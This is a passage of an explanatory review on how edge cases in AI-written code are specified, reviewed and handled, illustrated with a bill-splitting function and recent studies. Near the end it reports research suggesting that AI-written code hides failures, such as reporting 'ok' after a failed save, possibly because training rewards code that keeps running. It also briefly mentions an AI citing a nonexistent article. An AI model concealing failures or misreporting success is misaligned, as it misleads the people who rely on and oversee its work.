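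The median correctness rating was 3, the neutral answer, so at least half of the ratings were neutral or higher, even though the explanation contradicted the results above it. In the interviews, participants stressed that errors like this would quickly reduce their trust in a tool. Judging by the ratings, though, some reviewers may not notice such an error.

The survey measured opinions of the explanations, and no respondent had to decide what a function should do, so it can't show that pairs lead to better decisions. Some respondents also objected to the examples, such as a person 20 centimetres tall or a date with a negative year. These objections are useful in practice because they raise the question of whether the function should accept the input.

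Akbarova and colleagues turned the feedback into a list of seven requirements. Several apply to any question about an edge case: it should use a fixed layout, show what happens on both sides of the boundary, state assumptions, link to the relevant rule or code, and keep further detail available to those who need it.

### Offering a choice of behaviours

None of these formats routinely lists all plausible ways to handle a case. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Socrates that does. Each of its questions describes a class of inputs, such as tables with several rows for the same user, and offers a few possible results. The user picks one, or "none of the above" where the tool includes it.

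Socrates tries to choose questions that are easy to understand and that remove many candidate programs whatever the user answers. It measures this second quality by the share of programs that the least helpful answer would remove:

guaranteed removal = 1 − (largest group of programs with the same behaviour ÷ all programs)

For a headcount of minus two, six of the ten candidates above return an empty list and four raise an error. If an error counts as a behaviour, choosing either behaviour removes at least 40 percent of the candidates (1 − 6/10). TiCoder's formula gave the same disagreement a score of 0.

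Users answered these questions 38 percent more accurately than questions from earlier methods, which had them label individual examples. Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on table and JSON transformations, image editing and image search, so the benefit may differ for ordinary Python functions.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that keeps a permanent record of such decisions. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions, gives a reason for each answer and links to the relevant code. The user can add a comment. The decisions go into a list the user can edit, and a model writes tests for each one.

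Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one task and Claude Code for another, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described how their programs behaved. On average, 4.7 percent of the rules they described contradicted the code when they had used Aporia, and 12.1 percent did when they had used Claude Code. Nine of the 14 said Aporia had raised something they hadn't considered.

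Participants found the list of decisions very useful but rarely read the tests. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Reviewers may do the same with any format that proposes an answer, including the card below.

### A review card for `split_bill(100, -2)`

These findings suggest putting each decision on a short card. The earlier contract already requires a ValueError, so this case wouldn't need one. Suppose instead that the restaurant has only the original request.

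**What should happen if the headcount is below 1?**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | `split_bill(100, -2)`: a bill of 100 cents and minus two diners |
| What the code does now | Returns an empty list, with no error |
| Nearest valid call | `split_bill(100, 1)` returns [100] |
| How it could happen | A typing mistake, or a wrong subtraction in the calling code |
| What the request says | Not stated |
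| Proposed handling | Raise a ValueError |

| Option | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A. Raise a ValueError (proposed) | No list | The table can't pay until someone corrects the headcount. If no caller handles the error, the program stops. |
| B. Return an empty list (as now) | [] | Nobody pays the 100 cents, and nobody gets a warning. |
| C. Treat it as one diner | [100] | The restaurant gets its money, but one guest may pay for the whole table. |
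| D. Ignore the minus sign | [50, 50] | This is right if someone meant to type 2. Otherwise, the wrong number of people pay. |
| E. Something else | | The reviewer describes it. |
| F. I don't know | | The question stays open. |

No study has tested this exact card. Its options follow the approach in Socrates, its neighbouring call comes from the boundary pairs, and its open answer is there because of the problems with TiCoder's "undefined". Option A is the best choice for most restaurants, since a headcount of minus two is always a mistake and only a person can find out the right number.

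Software should fill in the calls and their results by running the code. A model can draft the proposal, the options and the consequences, but if it also writes the results, it could make the same kind of mistake GPT-4.1 made with the year 200. Someone who knows the calling code should check the consequences, because `split_bill` alone doesn't show what happens to an unpaid table.

The reviewer shouldn't have to read the test that records their answer. For option A, a test can check that headcounts of 0 and -2 both raise a ValueError. Keeping the card with the test lets a later developer see why the function rejects these inputs.

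### Grouping and ordering the cards

Cases belong on the same card if the same answer should apply to all of them. Headcounts of 0, -1 and -2 can share a card, although 0 currently raises an error and the others return an empty list. The card should include one example of each current result so that the reviewer doesn't assume all the cases give the same one.

A card can also cover too much. "Should the function reject negative numbers?" covers both negative headcounts, which are impossible, and refunds. A restaurant may well want to reject the headcounts and allow the refunds. A simple check is to pick the two least similar cases on a card and ask whether a sensible person could answer them differently. If so, they need separate cards.

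TiCoder and Socrates order their questions mainly by how many programs an answer would remove. This works well for choosing between programs, but it ignores how much harm a mistake would do. If 99 of 100 programs sometimes lose a cent, a question about it removes only one program in the worst case, even though the fault affects bills every evening.

For a human reviewer, it makes more sense to start with questions whose answers determine what else to ask. After that, silent failures should come before loud ones, and costly or frequent cases before minor or rare ones. For `split_bill`, the order might be:

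| Order | Question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are refunds allowed? | If so, someone must also decide who gets the odd cent of a refund |
| 2 | Who pays the odd cent? | Comes up every evening, and the restaurant loses money silently |
| 3 | What happens if the headcount is below 1? | Rare, but can lose a whole bill silently |
| 4 | Can the payment system handle a charge of zero? | Affects only free meals and tiny bills |
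| 5 | What is the largest party? | Very rare, and likely to fail loudly |

If strangers can call the function over the internet, the last question should move up, because an attacker can send a huge headcount on purpose.

Kasibatla and colleagues found in early trials that too many questions at once overwhelmed people, while too few left them waiting, so Aporia shows five at a time, which is a reasonable number to start with. Some participants were still unsure which question to answer first or when they had answered enough, so it helps to number the questions and show how many important ones are left.

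If the contract or the request already settles how to handle a case, it needs only a test, not a card. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests asking people where the expected behaviour is ambiguous and keeping their answers with the tests. It also says that these targeted questions need to be compared with having people approve every test. Until someone makes that comparison, deciding how many questions justify interrupting a reviewer is a matter of judgement.

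### When the reviewer doesn't know

A reviewer who doesn't know the answer shouldn't have to guess. "I don't know" is different from "this should never happen", which means the input is invalid and the usual decision is to raise an error. If the reviewer would be happy with any of the options, the developer can pick the simplest and record that choice.

Sometimes the reviewer doesn't understand the question. In the TiCoder study, people who had only the programs struggled to phrase their own questions until they had made up an example. The card could therefore replace "a headcount below 1" with a situation from the restaurant: "The till shows minus two guests at table 7. Should it stop, or print a bill?"

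If the reviewer understands the question but lacks the facts, the question should go to a named person who has them. For example, a contact at the payment provider will know whether it accepts a charge of zero. The card stays open until that person replies.

The code still has to do something in the meantime. For an invalid input, the safest temporary choice is usually to raise an error, because no money moves and someone will notice. For a valid input, refusing could be worse than using an imperfect rule. A bill-splitting function can't reject every bill that doesn't divide evenly among three diners, so it could charge the first diner the odd cent for now. The shares would add up to the total, and nobody would be more than a cent worse off.

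The developer should mark the test for a temporary rule as provisional and add a date to revisit the question. Otherwise, the test will keep passing, and a later developer may mistake the rule for the owner's decision.

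## What reviewers overlook

A review card shows the reviewer a case that somebody has already found. Often, though, a reviewer gets only finished code and passing tests, and has to notice the missing case without help. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people do this, first in interviews and then in an experiment.

The 12 interviewees, eight students and four professionals, all used AI regularly. They checked its work less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when it had done well so far. Some did this on purpose, while others realised only later, including one who became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. A long exchange with the AI didn't prove that someone was being careful, because people could keep replying "yes", "no" or "fix this" without thinking about the content.

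### An experiment with silent defects

In the experiment, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct for two tasks. For two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. For the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

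Reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 percent. They noticed visible failures much more readily, though this was partly by design, since nobody could hand over a task until its checks passed.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 8% | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Omits members from every class after their first | 25% | 4.08 |
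| Show each machine's status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 33% | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Uses the first request listed, not the earliest | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 50% | 3.83 |
| Add up charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 75% | 4.50 |

The defect in the first row is a pure boundary mistake. The code uses `<=` where it needs `<`, and only one person in twelve fixed it. With so few people per task, the percentages are rough.

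Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. This fits the earlier finding that people without a written specification overestimated their code's pass rate by about 23 points. Time was a better indicator than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But repairing a defect also takes time, so this doesn't show that participants who missed a defect would have found it by looking longer.

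Python skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Kaufman and colleagues had 86 programmers judge generated assertions and found no link between experience and accuracy, so it would be unwise to rely on a senior reviewer to notice a missing case.

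A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence because the second group had six people.

### Checks that can reveal the defect

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks. The table shows how far they got.

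| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Generic checks include rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. Running code reveals a defect only if the reviewer uses an input on which the faulty version and a correct one behave differently. For `split_bill`, the missing cent shows up only when the total isn't a multiple of the headcount.

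| Check | Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Run `split_bill(100, 2)` again | [50, 50] | Nothing about uneven bills |
| Run `split_bill(90, 3)` | [30, 30, 30] | Nothing, because 90 divides evenly by 3 |
| Run `split_bill(100, 3)` | [33, 33, 33] | The missing cent, if the reviewer adds up the shares |

A reviewer who tests a bill-splitting function on 100 cents with 2, 4, 5 and 10 diners will see four correct results and may feel thorough. Even with 3 diners, the reviewer can miss the error, because three equal shares of 33 cents look fair. Before running the code, it helps to write down the rule that the shares must add up to 100.

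After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8 percent in the first round to 51.4 percent in the second. They made additional checks about as often as before and improved mainly by recognising more of the defects. One participant said that seeing the results had made them suspect a trap. Reviewers rarely get such a warning in everyday work, so the first-round figure may be the better guide, although people might also try harder when real money is involved.

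Kaufman and colleagues studied a generated assertion for a function that returns the values two lists share, without duplicates. The assertion was wrong in an edge case, when the first list repeated a shared value, but only 10 percent of the participants who saw it recognised that it was wrong. Plain-English explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made people more confident than they were with no explanation, and less accurate than they were with a complete one.

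Ten other people thought aloud as they judged assertions. They used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they had suspected it was wrong before using the counterexample. A reviewer who looks for counterexamples only when code seems wrong is unlikely to find a missing case in code that seems right.

### How people review agents' changes

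In a study of 33,596 coding agents' pull requests in popular GitHub projects, 84 percent had no recorded human review (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*). This includes 61.4 percent with no recorded review by a person or an AI, and another 22.7 percent reviewed only by AI agents. The 61.4 percent figure is widely repeated as the share without human review, including in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026).

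A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so even this doesn't prove that nobody looked. It also doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular, because in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers left a trace on 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2 percent on people's.

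*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14 percent by early 2026. But for 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. If the code misses an edge case, that developer may well have overlooked it too when writing the request to the agent.

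More frequent review isn't necessarily more careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent between the first and second half of each person's reviews, and comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between their earliest and latest reviews. The researchers suspect habituation but cannot rule out that the agents' code improved. Agarwal and colleagues think these results contradict their own trend, but both could be true if more changes get a review and each review is lighter.

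#### What reviewers comment on

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) sorts the comments from 18,000 code reviews by topic. Of the expert human comments, 44.4 percent concern correctness and reliability, a category that includes input validation. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) sorted 19,007 comments on pull requests written by AI agents. Correct behaviour and new features accounted for 38.5 percent of these comments, and testing for a little over 5 percent. Haider and Zimmermann don't mention removing comments by AI reviewers, who wrote 71.6 percent of the comments that Duma and colleagues counted in the same collection of pull requests, so their figures may describe AI reviewers more than people. Neither study counts edge cases separately.

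Human reviewers also seem to ask less about agent-written code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), comments aimed at understanding the code made up 31 percent of human reviewers' comments on human-written code and 17 percent on agent-written code. One reason may be that no human author is there to answer. This is still a loss, because questions such as "Can `n` be zero here?" often reveal missing cases.

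Some of the missed problems surface soon after the merge. In the projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, 3.7 percent of agents' merged changes needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3 percent of people's. Within the same project, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. The true rates are probably higher for both, since the later defects in Foresight-SWE took a median of 88 days to repair.

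### Leaving the check to a model

The simplest way to delegate a review is to ask the agent to check its own work. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar program and grouped them by how many tests they passed and how well they could explain their solutions. The two of the four groups that requested such checks most often also spent the smallest share of their time running their own command-line tests.

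One of those groups was a single developer, who requested a check in 29.5 percent of prompts. The code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer scored 0 out of 14 for understanding and admitted to not really looking at any files. Ten people are too few to establish a general pattern.

Another option is to give the code to a separate model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) had two models judge 492 AI-written Python functions, 258 of which were wrong. When given the task description, GPT-4o judged 68.5 percent of the functions correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9 percent. Rejecting every function would have been correct 52.4 percent of the time.

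GPT-4o also rejected about 58 percent of the 164 official HumanEval solutions. Some of these rejections may have been right, since Liu and colleagues found mistakes in 18 of the solutions while building EvalPlus, but those mistakes explain only a small part of the rejections.

Because of these errors, Cihan and colleagues advise keeping a person in the review process. They suggest that a model review every change, and that a person called the "Review Responsible" then decide whether the change is critical or complex enough to need a human reviewer too. They also want people to stay accountable and keep learning from one another's code, which would matter even if the models made fewer mistakes.

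Both models are now old, but newer ones still miss bugs and reject correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark of hardware designs, reports that model reviewers rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a similar tendency to overcorrect when models judge whether code meets its requirements. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a test of multi-round reviews, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were fairly balanced, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 were too cautious about reporting defects and missed many.

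False alarms are also a problem. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45.2 percent of agents' pull requests that had only AI reviewers and 68.4 percent of those that had only human reviewers, and that much of the AI feedback was noise. The gap doesn't show that AI review did harm, because maintainers may have chosen to review the more promising changes themselves.

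If a model claims that an edge case is missing, it should supply an input that shows the problem, and someone should run that input to check the warning. *RTLReviewBench* similarly advises teams to treat a model's explanations as claims to verify and settle disagreements between models by simulation.

### Signs that a review took place

An approval, a long comment thread or a lot of activity is poor evidence that anyone considered the edge cases. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62 percent of the task without typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it.

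A more useful record has three entries for each case: a decision, a reason, and an input that someone ran.

| Case | Decision | Reason | Input and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven bill | The first diners pay the spare cents | The shares must add up to the total | `split_bill(100, 3)` returns [34, 33, 33] |
| Headcount below 1 | Raise a ValueError | Only a person can find the right headcount | `split_bill(100, -2)` raises a ValueError |

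The input is the hardest entry to fake, because anyone can run it again. It is also worth running it on the old, faulty version to see whether the result changes. In both rows, the one-line `split_bill` gives a different result from the new version, so these checks can tell the two apart. Both versions return the same result for `split_bill(100, 2)`, so a record that listed only that input would not distinguish them.

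The record should also name the reviewer, preferably someone other than the person who prompted the agent. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs of approvals. No study has tested whether these measures reduce the number of missed cases.

### Choosing what to check

One objection to checking everything is that it takes more work than it saves. Agents can multiply the amount of code each developer produces, while the number of reviewers stays the same. Many of the practitioners quoted by Agarwal and colleagues say overloaded reviewers start to skim. Dissanayake and colleagues agree that exhaustive review would defeat the purpose of delegating the work.

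A rough calculation can show when a check is worthwhile:

expected saving = chance of a defect × chance that the check finds it × cost of the defect

Suppose a restaurant uses the one-line function to split 200 bills a night, each between three diners. The function loses an average of one cent per bill, or 2 dollars a night and 730 dollars a year. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a defect and a reviewer's check finds half of them, the check saves an average of 36.50 dollars in the first year. It takes five minutes, which costs 5 dollars at 60 dollars an hour. For a script that splits a single dinner bill, the defect costs at most two cents, so the check isn't worth it.

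These numbers are invented, but the harm a defect does usually varies far more than the effort of checking for it. This supports the risk-based policies that some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study recommend, in which people approve only important changes and automatic checks handle the rest. The researchers propose that such a policy shortens waiting times and that requiring human approval for every change lengthens them, but they drew this from blogs and Reddit threads and haven't tested it.

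The number of commits in a change, the separate saved steps that make it up, is another clue to whether it will need a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, an agent's change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix later. Most of the other things a reviewer could see at the time of merging barely differed between changes that later needed a fix and those that didn't.

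Reviewers cannot rely much on their own sense of when to look closer. Across the six tasks in the experiment, average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8 to 75 percent. It is therefore safer to decide before seeing the code which functions need a close check, based on how much harm a wrong result would do and who would notice it.

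## Writing the agreed handling without hiding failures

Even when the owner has made the right decision about an edge case, the code that implements it can be wrong, and the result can be worse than no handling at all. For example, a program that catches the error caused by a headcount of zero and carries on may hide a problem that somebody would have noticed if the program had crashed.

### Two versions of `split_bill`

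Under the full contract, `split_bill` needs three guard clauses and a rule for the spare cents:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, n):
    if type(total_cents) is not int or type(n) is not int:
        raise ValueError("total_cents and n must be whole numbers")
    if total_cents < 0:
        raise ValueError(f"total_cents must not be negative, got {total_cents}")
    if n < 1:
        raise ValueError(f"n must be at least 1, got {n}")
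    share, spare = divmod(total_cents, n)
    return [share + 1] * spare + [share] * (n - spare)
```

`divmod` returns the quotient and remainder together. The guard clauses use `raise` instead of `assert` because Python skips assertions in optimised mode.

The next version also deals with errors, in a sense:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, n):
    try:
        return [total_cents // n] * n
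    except Exception:
        return []
```

At a glance, this code may look careful, and none of the problem calls in the table below makes it crash.

| Call | Original one-line version | Version that catches everything | Version with guard clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `split_bill(100, 3)` | [33, 33, 33] | [33, 33, 33] | [34, 33, 33] |
| `split_bill(100, -2)` | [] | [] | ValueError |
| `split_bill(100, 0)` | ZeroDivisionError | [] | ValueError |
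| `split_bill("100", 3)` | TypeError | [] | ValueError |

The `except` clause affects only the two calls that raised exceptions, making them fail silently like the two that already did.

It also catches errors unrelated to headcounts. Suppose a later developer misspells `total_cents` inside the `try` statement. Python raises a NameError, the handler catches it, and the function returns an empty list for every bill, so the restaurant could fail to charge anyone.

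### Guard, catch, pass on or return a default

There are four common ways to write a decision into code.

| Method | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guard clause | The code can recognise an invalid input before using it | `split_bill` raises a ValueError for zero diners |
| Specific catch | The failure may occur despite any checks, and this function can do something useful about it | `charge_table` has a waiter check the headcount |
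| Passing the error on | This function can do nothing useful about the failure | `charge_table` lets a lost connection reach `close_evening` |
| Default value | The owner has decided that the default is the right answer | A bill with no tip entered has a tip of 0 |

For zero diners, a programmer could also catch the ZeroDivisionError and raise a ValueError instead. But that wouldn't help with minus two diners, because dividing by −2 raises no exception. A guard clause can handle both cases because it tests the condition the owner cares about and doesn't depend on Python raising an error.

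Guard clauses are less reliable for files and networks. A program can check that a file exists, and another program can delete it a moment later. It makes more sense to try to open the file and catch the `OSError`.

A catch belongs in a function that can act on the error, which here means `charge_table`:

```python
def charge_table(table):
    try:
        shares = split_bill(table.total_cents, table.guests)
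    except ValueError as error:
        table.status = "needs checking"
        notify_waiter(table, error)
        return
    charge_cards(table, shares)
    table.status = "paid"
```

The `try` block contains a single call, so the handler can't catch a ValueError from the card payment by mistake. The code marks the table as paid only after the payment goes through. If the connection drops during the payment, the error passes to `close_evening` and the table stays unpaid in the records, although someone may have to check whether the first card was charged.

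Returning a default is the riskiest of the four methods because the caller may not be able to tell the default from an ordinary result. A tip of 0 is fine because it is what the guest owes, but an empty list of shares makes an unfinished calculation look finished.

### Telling the model which condition to check

*From Misuse to Mastery* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how models write such handling, tested ChatGPT on 92 short Java tasks and reviewed the code. In 81 cases, the code did not handle at least one exception that Java's documentation lists for a library function it used. The researchers then tried three additions to the prompt. The table shows how many of the 92 programs fell into each group.

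| Addition to the prompt | Incomplete handling | Wrong exception | Misuse of try-catch | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| A general reminder about exceptions | 35 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| The name of the exception | 4 | 0 | 41 | 47 |
| The name and the condition that causes it | 3 | 0 | 0 | 89 |

ChatGPT often wrapped the code in a `try` statement when it had only the exception's name, but wrote a guard clause once it also had the condition. The increase in programs labeled as misusing try-catch, from 5 to 41, may be somewhat exaggerated. Each program got only one label and incomplete handling took priority, so some of the 81 programs originally given that label could have misused try-catch too. Still, "if n is below 1, raise a ValueError" is a better instruction than "handle ValueError" because it states the condition.

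The figure of 81 makes the problem look worse than it is. For example, one task was to swap two entries in a list. ChatGPT's code didn't check the positions, so the reviewers labelled its handling incomplete. But the Java functions it called already raise an exception for a position outside the list. The version the researchers recommend checks the position and raises the same exception, so a caller would hardly notice the difference.

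Ren and colleagues automated the best prompt in a method called KPC. They collected 19,057 exceptions and the conditions that trigger them from the documentation of 11,477 Java functions. ChatGPT writes the code and lists the library functions it used. KPC looks up the exceptions for those functions, asks ChatGPT which ones the code doesn't handle, and has it rewrite the code until no unhandled exceptions remain.

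On a sample of 384 tasks, the researchers approved the exception handling in 56 of ChatGPT's ordinary programs and 380 of KPC's. The difference was much smaller in automatically generated tests, which found 31 bugs in the ordinary programs and 13 in KPC's. These tests therefore found no bugs in most of the code that the researchers had rejected.

KPC also depends on what the documentation covers. Java's function for splitting text throws an exception if the text is null, but its documentation didn't list that exception, so KPC missed it. Library documentation won't cover an application's own rules, such as whether a restaurant accepts refunds.

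### Agents that add handlers

*Seeker* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides exception handling among five agents. The first breaks the code into manageable parts, the second finds fragile lines, and the third looks up which exceptions might occur there. The fourth ranks the possible ways to handle these exceptions, and the fifth writes the handlers. The agents share a reference collection that describes when each Java exception occurs and how to respond to it. This helps them catch a specific exception instead of a general one, which is difficult because Java's built-in exceptions form a tree with 433 entries.

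A model acting as reviewer approved 92 percent of the handlers Seeker wrote for 750 fragile pieces of Java code, compared with 24 percent of those produced with a plain prompt. The main comparison also used five other measures, such as similarity to the original handlers, but none of the six involved running the code.

In Seeker's own demonstration, a method trims the whitespace from a string and prints it. If the string is null, the original method raises an exception. Seeker's version catches the exception, prints "NullPointer" and returns. The handler catches a specific type of exception, as good practice recommends, but it hides the failure from the calling code.

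This follows partly from how Seeker works. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues say they treat only the try-catch block as best practice, and not raising an exception, because a caller has to catch a raised exception eventually. That is true, but the caller may be the only part of the program with enough information to handle it.

#### How the handlers perform when someone runs them

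Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CatchAll*, took 100 handlers from four Android apps, had several methods write replacements, and ran unit tests that trigger each exception. With GPT-4o as the model, the results were:

| Method | Replacements that passed |
|---|---|
| KPC | 9% |
| Plain prompt | 13% |
| Seeker | 15% |
| RepoCoder (a general tool that searches the project for relevant code) | 25% |
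| CatchAll | 29% |

Even CatchAll, which Tao and colleagues developed, failed on most of the cases. Seeker was barely better than a plain prompt, although its handlers had won over 92 percent of the time when a model judged them. The two experiments used different code, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model's approval is clearly weak evidence that a handler works.

According to Tao and colleagues, KPC did badly because it simply raises the caught exception again. That might be the right choice in another program. These tests measure whether a handler does what the app's developers wanted, and a method can't determine that without information from the project.

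CatchAll uses the chain of calls around the code, the exceptions other projects catch for the same library functions, and the way those projects handle them. Without the information on library functions, its score fell from 29 to 9 percent. But imitating other projects can also copy handling that hides failures. The sample pattern in CatchAll's instructions catches any RuntimeException, a very broad type in Java, then logs it and substitutes a default value. If the original developers hid a failure this way, a replacement that also hides it may pass the test.

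### Starting from a test that expects an exception

The owner can record the decision more directly in a test. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ExCoder, a tool that starts from tests that expect an exception and has a model add the missing checks. With ExCoder, the developer specifies which exceptions to handle, whereas Seeker and KPC try to infer them.

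To test it, they took 304 Java methods from 75 projects, removed the statements that raise exceptions along with the conditions around them, and kept the developers' tests. ExCoder runs the tests and gives the model five kinds of information:

- how to create the required exception;
- which variables and functions the new code can use;
- which exceptions already occur inside the method during the tests;
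- which lines the tests reach;
- which other tests check the method's normal behaviour.

The table shows pass@1 for GPT-5 Mini.

| Information in the prompt | Developers' tests | Developers' and tool-generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| The method and the tests that expect an exception | 82.7% | 65.5% |
| The same, with ExCoder's additions | 95.0% | 77.3% |

The tools EvoSuite and Randoop generated an average of 77 tests per method, treating the original code as correct, so some of the failures may involve behaviour that nobody intended. But the drop of almost 18 points suggests that the developers' tests left a good deal of behaviour unchecked.

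Zhong and colleagues examined this with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32b. With ExCoder, the model produced code that passed all the developers' tests for 263 methods, but in about a quarter of these, the new code still behaved differently from the original. In 63 percent of the differences, the new code's checks were too lenient and accepted some inputs the original would have rejected. In another 12 percent, the checks were too strict.

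One example comes from a library for the blogging site Tumblr. A video post can have either an embed code (a string) or a video file, but not both. The developers' test sets the embed code to "something", adds a file and expects an exception. The original method raises the exception whenever the embed code isn't null. The generated method raises it only if the embed code is also not empty, so it lets someone add a file when the embed code is an empty string.

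Programmers commonly treat a string as missing if it is null, is empty, or contains only blanks. The value "something" is none of these, so the test is consistent with all three rules. A second test with an empty string would have ruled out the generated version.

The same can happen with `split_bill`. Suppose the owner wants a ValueError for any headcount below 1. The table shows which tests each possible guard clause would pass.

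| Condition in the guard clause | −2 raises a ValueError | 0 raises a ValueError | 1 returns [100] |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n < 0` | passes | fails | passes |
| `n == 0` | fails | passes | passes |
| `n < 2` | passes | passes | fails |
| `n < 1` | passes | passes | passes |

At least two wrong conditions would pass any one of these tests, but only the right one of the four passes all three. The test on the valid side of the boundary is easy to forget because it doesn't involve an error.

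### Whether generated code hides more failures

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, proposes that AI-written code hides failures because of how companies train the models. When people rate a model's code, a crash makes a worse impression than a wrong or incomplete result. This could teach the model to write code that keeps running even when its result is wrong or incomplete. Parris calls this the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis.

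AIRA is also the name of a scanner with 15 checks for code that conceals its failures. Thirteen are automatic and two need a person. They include:

- reporting success after an important operation has failed;
- catching broad types of exception and ignoring them;
- returning None both when there is nothing to return and when something went wrong;
- carrying on after a failed start-up;
- repeating an operation such as a payment without protection against doing it twice;
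- testing normal behaviour much more than failures.

For example, one function tries to save some data. If that fails, it logs a warning and then returns the status "ok".

Parris ran the scanner on 955 files that AI agents had written or changed and 955 files from human contributors, with a similar mix of languages and file sizes. It reported 415 high-severity findings in the AI group and 231 in the human group, or 0.435 and 0.242 per file. The AI group had more in each of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The exception-handling check showed the largest gap, with 263 failures in the AI group and 185 in the human group. The human files did worse on background tasks, and several other checks showed almost no difference.

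The scanner applies fixed rules, and its findings aren't confirmed defects. Parris acknowledges that some of the flagged behaviour may be intentional. The groups also weren't matched by what the code does. Code that calls a payment service needs more handlers than code that formats text, so the gap could partly reflect the kinds of work people give to agents.

A few files can also distort such averages. In a smaller pilot study, a single file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in the human TypeScript group. The pilot found a 1.32-fold difference overall and almost none in Python, while the larger study found a 1.80-fold difference overall and a 2.27-fold difference in Python. Parris is the sole author and developed both the scanner and the hypothesis, so an independent replication would be valuable.

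In a side experiment, Parris had an LLM run the same checks. For two of the three files it examined individually, the LLM marked as passed every check that the scanner had marked as failed. Parris takes this as a sign that models also overlook hidden failures when they review code. But the scanner's findings could have been false alarms, and we can't tell unless someone verifies them.

#### Training or imitation

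None of this tests the proposed cause. That would require comparing the same model before and after training on human ratings, which Parris suggests as future work. The effect should also depend on what the training rewards. If a test expects [34, 33, 33], returning an empty list scores no better than crashing. Hiding an error earns a higher reward only if the reward depends on the program finishing, or on people who don't look closely at the result.

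Models could also have learned the habit from human code, as Zhang and colleagues suggest in the *Seeker* paper. They cite a 2020 study in which up to 62.91 percent of exception handlers broke good practice, for example by catching general exceptions. They say the study covered many open-source projects, but its title refers to a single large one. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) also lists improper exception handling among the typical problems of mature, human-written Java code. Imitation can't be the whole explanation if AI-written code really hides failures nearly twice as often as human code, but that comparison depends on the scanner's accuracy.

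#### Exceptions that are too general

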